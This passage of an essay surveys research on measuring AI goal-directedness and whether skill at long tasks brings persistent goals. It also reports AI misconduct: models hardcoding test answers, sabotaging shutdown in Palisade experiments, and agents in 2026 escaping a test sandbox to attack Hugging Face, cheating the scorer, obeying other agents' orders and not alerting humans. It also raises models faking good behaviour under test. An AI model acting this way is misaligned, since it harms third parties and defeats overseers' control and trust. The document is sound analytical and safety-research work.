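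The score also depends on which goal the observer tests. For the goal of turning left, the device gets a full bit in every column, which is the same problem as Shah's twitching robot. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. The measure is only informative if the observer chooses a target outside the system's own actions. A system may score low because the observer never tested for the outcome it is really pursuing, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

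The evidence adds up over repeated trials. After 20 trials, the animal that succeeds 90% of the time will typically have scored 10.6 bits, which makes its record about 1,600 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under guessing. But a longer task also has a higher maximum score, so a raw total from a hundred-step project can't show that an AI is more goal-directed than one that scored less on ten steps.

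When the observer doesn't know the goal, an algorithm can search for the one that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with programs that had to cross a small grid beside a cliff. When the rewarded region was a single square, the best possible program scored 37.8 (in natural-log units) for the goal of reaching it. When the region was four squares long, that score fell to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to hit by chance. But the search found a goal that scored 35.4. The program was heading for the nearest of the four squares, so a narrower goal than the rewarded one predicted its path better. An observer who used the search to infer what the designers had rewarded would have been slightly wrong.

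They also proved a theorem about means and ends. If a company's choices affect its profits only through its sales, the company will score at least as high for some goal about sales as for any goal about profits. An observer can therefore find evidence of an AI's goal for next year in what it brings about tomorrow. But in such cases the measure can't distinguish an instrumental goal from a final one. To tell them apart, the observer needs a situation in which higher sales would lower profits.

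The method also has practical limits. The observer has to be able to run other programs in the same environment, and the calculation may take too much computing power for anything complicated. MacDermott and colleagues ran only small experiments. Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a related measure that compares how likely a program is under two ways of generating programs, one more goal-directed than the other. This measure also needs a well-defined environment.

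### Looking inside a language model

An AI that keeps failing at a task may either not be pursuing it or just be bad at it. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues tried to distinguish these by estimating what language models could do and then working out how well they would perform if they fully used those abilities. They found that goal-directedness differed measurably from performance.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model released by OpenAI, grids in text form and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

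Every move the model made on open grids was on a shortest route, compared with 67% of its moves in the mazes. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal, which changes the correct moves but not the difficulty. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance. Like moving the cheese, this test rules out a habit such as always heading right.

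In a further test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. On a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%).

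Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress, and that this association competed with the prompt. If so, the prompt was not the only influence on the model's behaviour. This falls well short of showing that the model had a goal of its own, because nobody tested whether it would get round obstacles to reach a useless key.

The researchers decoded the model's internal map of the grid using probes, which are small networks trained to read information from another network's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. Across grid sizes, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal.

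The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one, at about 87% against 83%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to requiring each probe to name a single position. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but every extra candidate also makes it easier to explain any move, which is a small-scale version of the triviality objection. Editing the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers edited all the layers at once, so it isn't clear that the model was using the information the probes found.

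Still, the study shows how internal evidence can help. An observer who saw only the failures in the mazes might have concluded that the model was not trying to reach the goal, but the probes offer another explanation. The experiment couldn't reveal whether the model had a lasting goal, because the prompt always named the goal and the researchers never told the model to stop pursuing it.

### The case that observers supply the goals

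Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen to describe it with, rather than a property the system has on its own.

Much of their case concerns how precisely anyone can state a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, to have cheese now and eat it later, or only to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by finding a situation where they lead to different choices. Offering the mouse bread, for example, could help show whether it wants cheese or only to stop being hungry. But there is always another pair of possible goals, and the experimenter can't test them all.

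They also describe cases in which a goal does not affect behaviour. In a grid without cheese, a hungry mouse and an aimless one may wander in the same way. In a grid where both directions lead into a black hole, even a mouse that wanted to reach the hole would have no reason to prefer either direction. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives 0 in such cases, which is correct if the score is meant to measure evidence of a goal. Detecting the goal would require a better experiment, in which having the goal changes what the mouse does.

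Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To work out which goals best explain their behaviour, we have to model each mouse's beliefs about the other's beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Companies increasingly use AI agents that deal with people and with one another, so situations like this are likely to be the norm.

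Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about measuring goals from a system's internals. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, might pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow has no internal representation of cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fair evidence that raw weights are hard to interpret, but probes such as those of Arghal and colleagues use a network's activity while it runs, which may be easier to interpret.

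Interpretationism, a related position in philosophy, holds that to want something is to be a system whose behaviour makes most sense on the assumption that it wants it. Goldstein and Lederman applied this approach to chatbots in 2025. An interpreter has to make sense of everything a system does, and a chatbot may write a love poem in one conversation and correct a tax return in the next. Attributing to it one lasting desire to do roughly what users ask would be simpler than attributing a new desire for each conversation. On that reading, even an AI that pursues only assigned goals has one goal of its own, and Herd wants developers to build something close to this.

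Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer chooses the question, but it doesn't follow that the answer is also up to the observer. An object's speed depends on what it is measured against, but everyone who uses the same reference point will get the same result. Likewise, two researchers who agree on the cheese, the grid and the range of possible explanations will calculate the same 0.53 bits. Dennett took the same view of the intentional stance.

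Rajcic and Søgaard instead recommend putting AI agents into realistic simulations and watching what they do, without trying to define their goals. They accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings. Simulation would help with the problem of several agents, but they acknowledge that people may later use the agents in ways nobody simulated. This weakness matters because one of the main reasons for attributing a goal to an agent is to predict what it will do in a new situation.

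### Telling an assigned goal from a system's own

Measuring goal-directedness relative to a chosen goal may be enough to settle some parts of the dispute but not others. Soares predicts that AI will steer more consistently toward outcomes as it gets better at long tasks. Researchers can test this by treating the task's outcome as the goal and checking how well it predicts the AI's behaviour. They don't need to know whether the goal is really the AI's own.

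Christiano's objection was that an AI might drop the goal as soon as someone gave it a different prompt. MacDermott and colleagues observe that when a system receives instructions, the observer has to include the instruction in the target to see how goal-directed the system is. This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of goal apart. Suppose a robot stands between a piece of cheese and an apple, whose positions change at random, and each trial begins with an instruction to fetch one or the other. Half the instructions say cheese. The same formula gives these scores, in bits per choice:

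| | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: get what the instruction names |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that always obeys | 0 | 1 |
| Robot that always fetches the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Robot that obeys, except that it fetches the cheese in 20% of trials when told to fetch the apple | 0.03 | 0.53 |

If every instruction said cheese, all three robots would score 1 for both goals. Most tests of AI agents are like this, because they give the agent a task and measure how well it does. To find out whether a goal belongs to the system, researchers have to change the instruction and keep everything else the same.

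The last robot shows that an average can hide a goal. It disobeys in one trial out of ten, always in favour of cheese, yet its score for wanting cheese is almost zero. Sorting the trials by instruction makes the pattern obvious, but only to someone who already suspects that cheese matters. If training leaves an AI pursuing a mix of things that nobody intended, as Soares expects, researchers may not know what to sort by. An algorithm that searches for the best-fitting goal can help, but it searches only among the outcomes that researchers record.

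*The Veto Variable* acknowledges that the measure shows only that behaviour fits some goal, not which goal is the agent's. It suggests that this may not matter, because its argument about human control applies to any goal that the agent holds as settled and that people could revoke. But a high score doesn't show that a goal is settled. For example, the obedient robot gets a full bit for following instructions, even though a new instruction is not an obstacle it has to remove.

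A capable AI could also behave differently because it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with bad goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that served its purposes. Such a system would score like the obedient robot as long as obedience was useful to it, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't expose it. Evidence from inside the model might, but the probes in their study were only used to locate a square named in the prompt, which is far easier than finding a goal nobody has thought to look for.

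## Does skill at long tasks bring persistent goals?

Suppose a museum asks an AI agent to turn its card catalogue into a database, which takes a week of work. On Thursday the director decides that she wants a printed guide instead, and tells the agent to drop the database. Everyone in this dispute expects much the same behaviour before then. If the agent is good at long tasks, it will find ways round cards it can't read and files that won't open. The disagreement is about whether it will drop the database when told to or keep trying to finish it.

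| | While the agent builds the database | After the director asks for a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | It holds to its target more firmly as it gets better at long tasks. | It may turn out to be pursuing something nobody asked for. |
| Christiano | It gets round obstacles. | It switches to the guide, though it might be after high ratings in both jobs. |
| Drexler | It gets round obstacles. | It switches to the guide, unless its training or prompt gave it some reason not to. |

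Soares and Yudkowsky write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Christiano links having wants to general competence rather than to skill at long tasks.

A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay pointed out that if a system succeeds at a task with probability p, the obstacles that defeat it can have a total probability of at most 1 − p. Suppose the catalogue takes 40 steps, and each has an independent 5% chance of a surprise that would ruin a fixed plan. Only 0.95^40 of the runs, or about 13%, will avoid a surprise, so an agent that finishes half the time must overcome one in at least 37% of its runs. Skill at long tasks therefore brings wanting in Soares's sense almost automatically. That part of the prediction is agreed, but the participant thought an argument for danger would need further assumptions.

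### A forecast about novels

A critic in the same discussion made a testable forecast, giving a 70% chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who didn't know which book was which, or language models that agreed with such people at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If this happened, the critic was 85% confident that AI could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Together, these figures put the chance of both at about 60%.

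No contest meeting these conditions seems to have taken place before the deadline. Even a clear win for the AI would not have settled the more important half of the forecast, because nobody had agreed on how to score "tool-like". Another participant said at the time that the critic had made everything precise except the thing people disagreed about. Someone else thought a good definition would take several scientific advances, and compared the problem to explaining what separates living things from nonliving matter.

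Under one proposal, a tool turns inputs into outputs, and nothing outside this job influences how it does so. A calculator is a tool in this sense, even inside a machine that pursues some goal. Suppose a model drafts a novel one chapter at a time, while a scaffold stores the outline and reminds the model that the gun in chapter 2 has to go off in chapter 20. The model may be as tool-like as GPT-4 while the whole system steers toward a particular ending. In that case, the critic and Soares could both have claimed to be right.

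Novels are also a weaker test of Soares's argument than they seem, although he used them as an example himself. His argument depends on surprises, and a novel contains few because its author decides what happens.

### How long a task AI can finish

Programming is easier to score because people can check whether the program works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their METR colleagues (2025) proposed the "50% time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

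According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first pay experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They then run each AI agent six times on every task and fit a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the agent's horizon is h, the curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

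The number b sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 80% for a half-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

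In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues put the best models' time horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra had expected 24 hours by the end of the year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is 48 times the 50-minute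 horizon from 20 months earlier.

The exact figures are uncertain, especially at the top. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

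Horizons may also be much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score the result. But it tries to choose tasks whose steps depend on one another. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, while a typical long task might involve fixing a program in which every repair exposes a new fault.

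AI has become far better at roughly the kind of task Soares had in mind, though less so where the work is messy. In 2023 the models were bad at long tasks and seemed to want little, which fitted both sides' views. If skill at long tasks brings persistent goals, those goals should be easier to find now than in 2023. METR's tests can't show whether the models have such goals, because each run gives the agent one task and stops when the task is over.

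### Do models try as hard as they can?

If being good at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same fact, as Soares claimed, then an AI that does a task well should also be one that applies itself fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the two separately. They defined goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve the goal it has been given, and scored it as:

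(actual result − result of acting at random) / (best result its abilities allow − result of acting at random)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17.2 cm if it used all its skill, and it actually reaches 16.1 cm. It gains 1.1 cm over random choices out of a possible 2.2 cm, so its score is 0.5. A less skilled model can still score 1 by doing as well as its skill allows.

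To estimate the best possible result, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For the tower task, they measured how accurately the model could find the height of a single block. Its measuring tool was typically off by about 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes they replaced one in five of its actions with a random one and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

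Most of the models did not use their full abilities, even with so few blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Two of its readings, 10.17 cm and 10.29 cm, were far too close for such an inaccurate tool to show which block was taller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort.

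Goal-directedness did not closely follow skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. This counts against the idea that competence and wanting are the same thing, at least on small tasks. Soares could reply that these models were also poor at long tasks, and that developers who wanted better agents would have to train them to be more goal-directed.

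The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task. The ranking was also similar in a test where a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat but did not bring it close to full effort, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. So a model seems to have a typical level of effort across tasks, which prompts change only a little.

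A model can work with a stable level of effort without having a goal of its own, just as a hard-working employee may care nothing about the company's product. Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully each model pursued the goal in its prompt, and they note that training may have given it other aims, such as finishing quickly, that compete with careful measuring. High effort also doesn't guarantee that a model will do what people meant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the hardest-working models in this study, but Anthropic found that it sometimes made a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers, as the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* notes.

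The study is also old for this field. Everitt and colleagues ran it in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the results of their actions.

### Holding a goal over a long run

An agent can start with full effort and still lose track of its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in their opening instructions, then put them in situations that pushed them toward competing objectives. All the models drifted to some degree, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the hardest setting.

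Arike and colleagues found that drift went with the agents' growing tendency to continue whatever they had been doing as their record of past actions got longer. Drift may therefore not be the start of a goal of the agent's own. After Thursday, with three days of database work in its record, the museum's agent might go on adding cards simply because that is what usually came next. If so, a locked file would probably stop it, whereas an agent that still wanted the database would look for another way to open the file.

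*The Hot Mess of AI* is a more direct challenge to Soares. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI goes wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". For example, suppose a café asks three agents to order 100 loaves a day:

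| What the agent orders | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 loaves | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 or 120, at random | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| 100 or 140, at random | 400 | 400 | 0.5 |

An agent that always orders 120 loaves when 100 are needed acts as if it wants extra bread. If it instead ordered 80 on some days and 120 on others, it would do just as badly on average, but no goal would explain its mistakes.

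Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, faults in real software, and questions about AI safety. On every task, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Because models often reason longer on harder questions, they also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning or more actions were again more erratic, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

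Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as erratic or more so, and that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently.

This result is surprising if Soares is right that AI steers more consistently as it gets better at long tasks, but it does not refute his claim, because the experiment measures only errors. Suppose a better model cuts its bias² from 400 to 20 and its variance from 400 to 80. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though its results are much more consistent. The horizons METR measures could not have grown so quickly if agents became hopelessly erratic on every long task. Both findings can be true if agents reach their targets more often but fail less predictably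 when they miss.

Bias isn't a reliable sign of a wrong goal, either. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time, even if it has no goals. GPT-5's consistent failures on a third of METR's two-hour tasks may only reflect gaps in its skill. Variance on a task can also hide consistency elsewhere. If an agent breaks a different part of a program on each run but takes extra computing time on every run, scoring only the program would make its behaviour look aimless.

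Hägele and colleagues also found that combining the results of several attempts made errors less erratic, as did giving models more room to reason. Companies that want reliable agents have strong reason to use such methods. If agents are erratic today, developers may soon fix that, which would also make agents better at pursuing any lasting goals they have.

### Do models prefer the same things from one prompt to the next?

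If a model has a goal of its own, that goal should show up in its choices whatever the prompt. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by repeatedly asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single ranking could account for the answers. No ranking can fit an erratic chooser who, like the fruit trader, often prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The rankings fitted the models' answers well, and they fitted better for larger models.

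The results were different when Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of safety questions. The models' replies varied more as their reasoning got longer, and Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently on nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected. The method may explain part of the difference. A model that has to pick A or B can disagree with an earlier answer in only one way, while two written replies can reach the same conclusion for different reasons and still count as different.

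Neither result shows what a model would do when it has a task to finish. People often rank a healthy diet above an unhealthy one and still eat unhealthy food. An AI might likewise have a stable ranking of outcomes but never act on it while following instructions. The evidence for stable preferences would be much stronger if the same ranking predicted which part an agent skimped on when two parts of a long task conflicted. Erratic answers about disconnection give little reason to expect that a model would firmly resist or firmly accept it.

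### Knowing the world without wanting anything from it

One participant in the 2023 discussion hoped that mathematics would connect long tasks to wanting. The participant mentioned the good regulator theorem, an old result linking control of a system to having a model of it, but didn't find it entirely satisfactory. There is now a stronger result for AI agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. It also shows how an observer can recover those predictions from the agent's choices alone.

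For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. An observer asks it to push the door ten times, but first to bet on how many times the door will open by stepping left for "at most six" or right for "more than six". "More than six" has a 65% chance, so a capable robot steps right. The observer then moves the dividing line to seven. "At most seven" has a 62% chance, so the robot steps left. The observer can tell from where the robot changes its bet that it treats the door's chance of opening as about 70%.

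With only one push, the robot's bet would show the observer only that the door opens more often than not. With a hundred pushes, the observer could estimate how often it opens much more precisely, and the robot would need to know this more precisely to bet well. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that agents need more accurate models as their goals become more complex or their performance improves. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

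This supports part of Soares's argument. He expected skill at long tasks to involve working out what the world is like, and the theorem shows that an agent must do this to be good at many different goals. It also suggests that, unlike the chess program, agents with varied jobs in the real world will have learned that they can be unplugged.

But the theorem is about knowledge, and it doesn't imply that the agent has any goal of its own. The robot can use the same predictions to open the door or to keep it shut. If anything, the theorem describes the kind of system Christiano had in mind. The proof assumes an agent that takes goals from outside and does nearly as well as possible at each one. An agent that secretly preferred open doors and sabotaged requests to keep them shut would fall short of that standard.

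The theorem allows for an agent with this skill to have a hidden goal, as long as the goal doesn't interfere often enough to spoil the agent's results. But it rules out treating an agent's detailed knowledge of the world as evidence that the agent wants something from the world.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

These studies measure how well models pursue a goal, how erratically they fail, what they say they prefer and what they must know. They don't test how much of an agent's old goal remains when a long job is replaced with another partway through. The museum's director did this, and researchers could do it deliberately.

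Researchers might train one copy of a model on tasks that take days and another copy on many short tasks, using the same amount of computing power, then check that both had about the same general ability. This check matters because Soares and Christiano disagree about whether wanting comes from skill at long tasks or from competence of any kind. Each copy would then work on the museum's database. The director would ask for the guide after an hour in some runs and after several days in others.

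The researchers would count how many of an agent's later actions helped the database but not the guide. To separate a goal from a habit, they would also lock the database after the change. An agent acting from habit might try to open it once or twice and move on, while one still pursuing the database would copy the cards elsewhere or ask a colleague for the password. Finally, both jobs could include the same side result, such as a visitor rating that the agent could raise by a method the director had forbidden. An agent that pursued the rating in both jobs would have something closer to a goal of its own than one that only finished the work it had started.

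If the copy trained on long tasks held on to the database more persistently, and more so with further training, that would strongly support Soares's view. If both copies dropped the database at once but pursued the rating equally, that would fit Christiano's expectation about reward. Drexler's view would gain some support if both switched cleanly and ignored the rating, unless something in their training had rewarded ratings.

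A clean switch to a new task would leave Soares's boldest claim open, because that claim is about AI that has grown much more capable than it was in training. He could say that today's models haven't reached that point. The agents might also recognise the experiment and behave well because of it. Arghal and colleagues warn that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as AI gets more capable. Companies could reduce the risk that agents recognise a test by looking at ordinary use, where customers change their minds about half-finished jobs every day and agents have less reason to be suspicious.

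## Do current AI agents keep to what they were told?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that some of their agents had gone far beyond their assigned tasks. Both companies published long accounts of what the agents did and wrote while doing it. The agents had worked for hours or days and met many obstacles, so these accounts bear directly on whether skill at long tasks brings persistent goals, though an agent can break its limits for several reasons.

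Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program pass ten tests. One test contains a mistake that no correct program could pass, so the agent rewrites the test. There are at least four ways to read what it did:

| Reading | What the agent was pursuing | What should stop it rewriting the test |
|---|---|---|
| Too much zeal for an assigned goal | Passing the tests, as the company asked | Cancelling the job |
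| Pursuit of reward | A high score | Scoring the work in a way that rewritten tests can't improve |
| Unclear instructions | What it thought the company wanted | Telling it that the tests are off limits |
| A goal of its own | Something it would pursue on any job | None of these, if rewriting the test serves that goal |

The same agent can fit more than one reading. An agent that chased high scores on every job, as Christiano expected, would also have a goal of its own. The table lists reward separately because developers would deal with it differently, by changing what they score.

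### Models that avoided shutdown

In the simplest case, from 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked language models to solve a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on to the remaining problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

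Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated whether the models interfered with shutdown out of self-preservation or because their instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told the models to complete the problems and also to allow a shutdown, but not which to put first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if it left problems unfinished. With that change, o3 and the smaller o4-mini stopped interfering altogether.

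One sentence should not remove a strong wish to survive, so the reanalysis is good evidence that such a wish does not explain these two models' behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstood the original instruction, because most people told by an employer to allow a shutdown would know what to do when one came. The new wording was both clearer and more forceful, and a model too focused on solving its maths problems might respond to the force rather than the clarity.

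Palisade answered with a larger study of 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Clearer and stronger instructions affected how often the models interfered. But some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

Some of Palisade's other results are hard to fit to any of the four readings. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, even though models are meant to give those instructions more weight. Models also resisted shutdown more when the prompt said they would never run again. That might reflect a goal of surviving or the imitation of human writing that Drexler described. Announcing the shutdown after the last maths problem would help to distinguish a survival goal from zeal to finish the task, because no work would be left.

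### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking skill, AI agents left their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, quoted OpenAI's first explanation, that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. This implies that the agents pursued the task too zealously, but details OpenAI published in August only partly support that explanation.

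OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. The test contained 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

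(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they reasoned for longer.

Some agents continued for days without improving their score. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they had also read a description of the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would check how they got the answer. They therefore kept looking for a way to make the answer look legitimate. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they had.

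This helps to distinguish devotion to a task from the pursuit of reward. An agent devoted to its task would want a real solution, and might stop once it decided that none existed. Many of these agents were confident that their tasks were impossible but kept working because they thought they could still get a passing score. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced it.

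Three outside researchers looked more closely at the agents' aims. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of agents' work on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. They had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest period for new arrivals, and list each agent's motives. An agent could have several:

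| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that many agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

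About 60 of the agents were labelled as mainly trying to understand the scoring program, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the pattern fits the pursuit of reward better than any other explanation.

The 66 agents that sought shared resources also fit Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. They often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, beyond possibly turning up something useful. They were trying to pass a single test, so this behaviour did not require a long-term goal.

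Unclear instructions explain little of this. The prompt specified which method the agents had to use and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that their behaviour was outside the task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI did find that agents with impossible tasks had no safe way out. It is now expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

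### Goals taken from other agents

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Some then drifted from their own tasks. One wrote that it had started with a hacking exercise and had since "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, meaning work for the group.

Other agents adopted goals from their peers. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover a real company's systems. Another agent then sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline, and it treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Accepting orders from another agent in this way breaks OpenAI's published rules.

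Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. One with a lot of computing time left agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each agent was only maximising its own score. But the agent had also reasoned that its chance of passing might already be close to zero, in which case it was giving up very little.

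Helping other agents looks in some ways like a goal of the model's own. Nobody had asked for it, and it appeared in agents with different tasks. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents are supposed to work together, and a lasting habit of helping could have the same origin. But these agents were all taking the same test, and most stood to gain from the same trick. The evidence for such a goal would be stronger if the model also neglected very different jobs, such as translating a letter, to help other agents.

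The agents of July 2026 were easy to redirect, like those Greenblatt described in 2023, but other agents were now writing the prompts. An AI with no lasting goal can be dangerous if it can't tell whose instructions to follow. According to *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face*, Greenblatt concluded from the investigation that researchers lack good ways to understand the aims of such groups of agents.

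OpenAI quotes some agents that read the messages, decided that the activity was wrong and took no part in it. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message system before the attack, over 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

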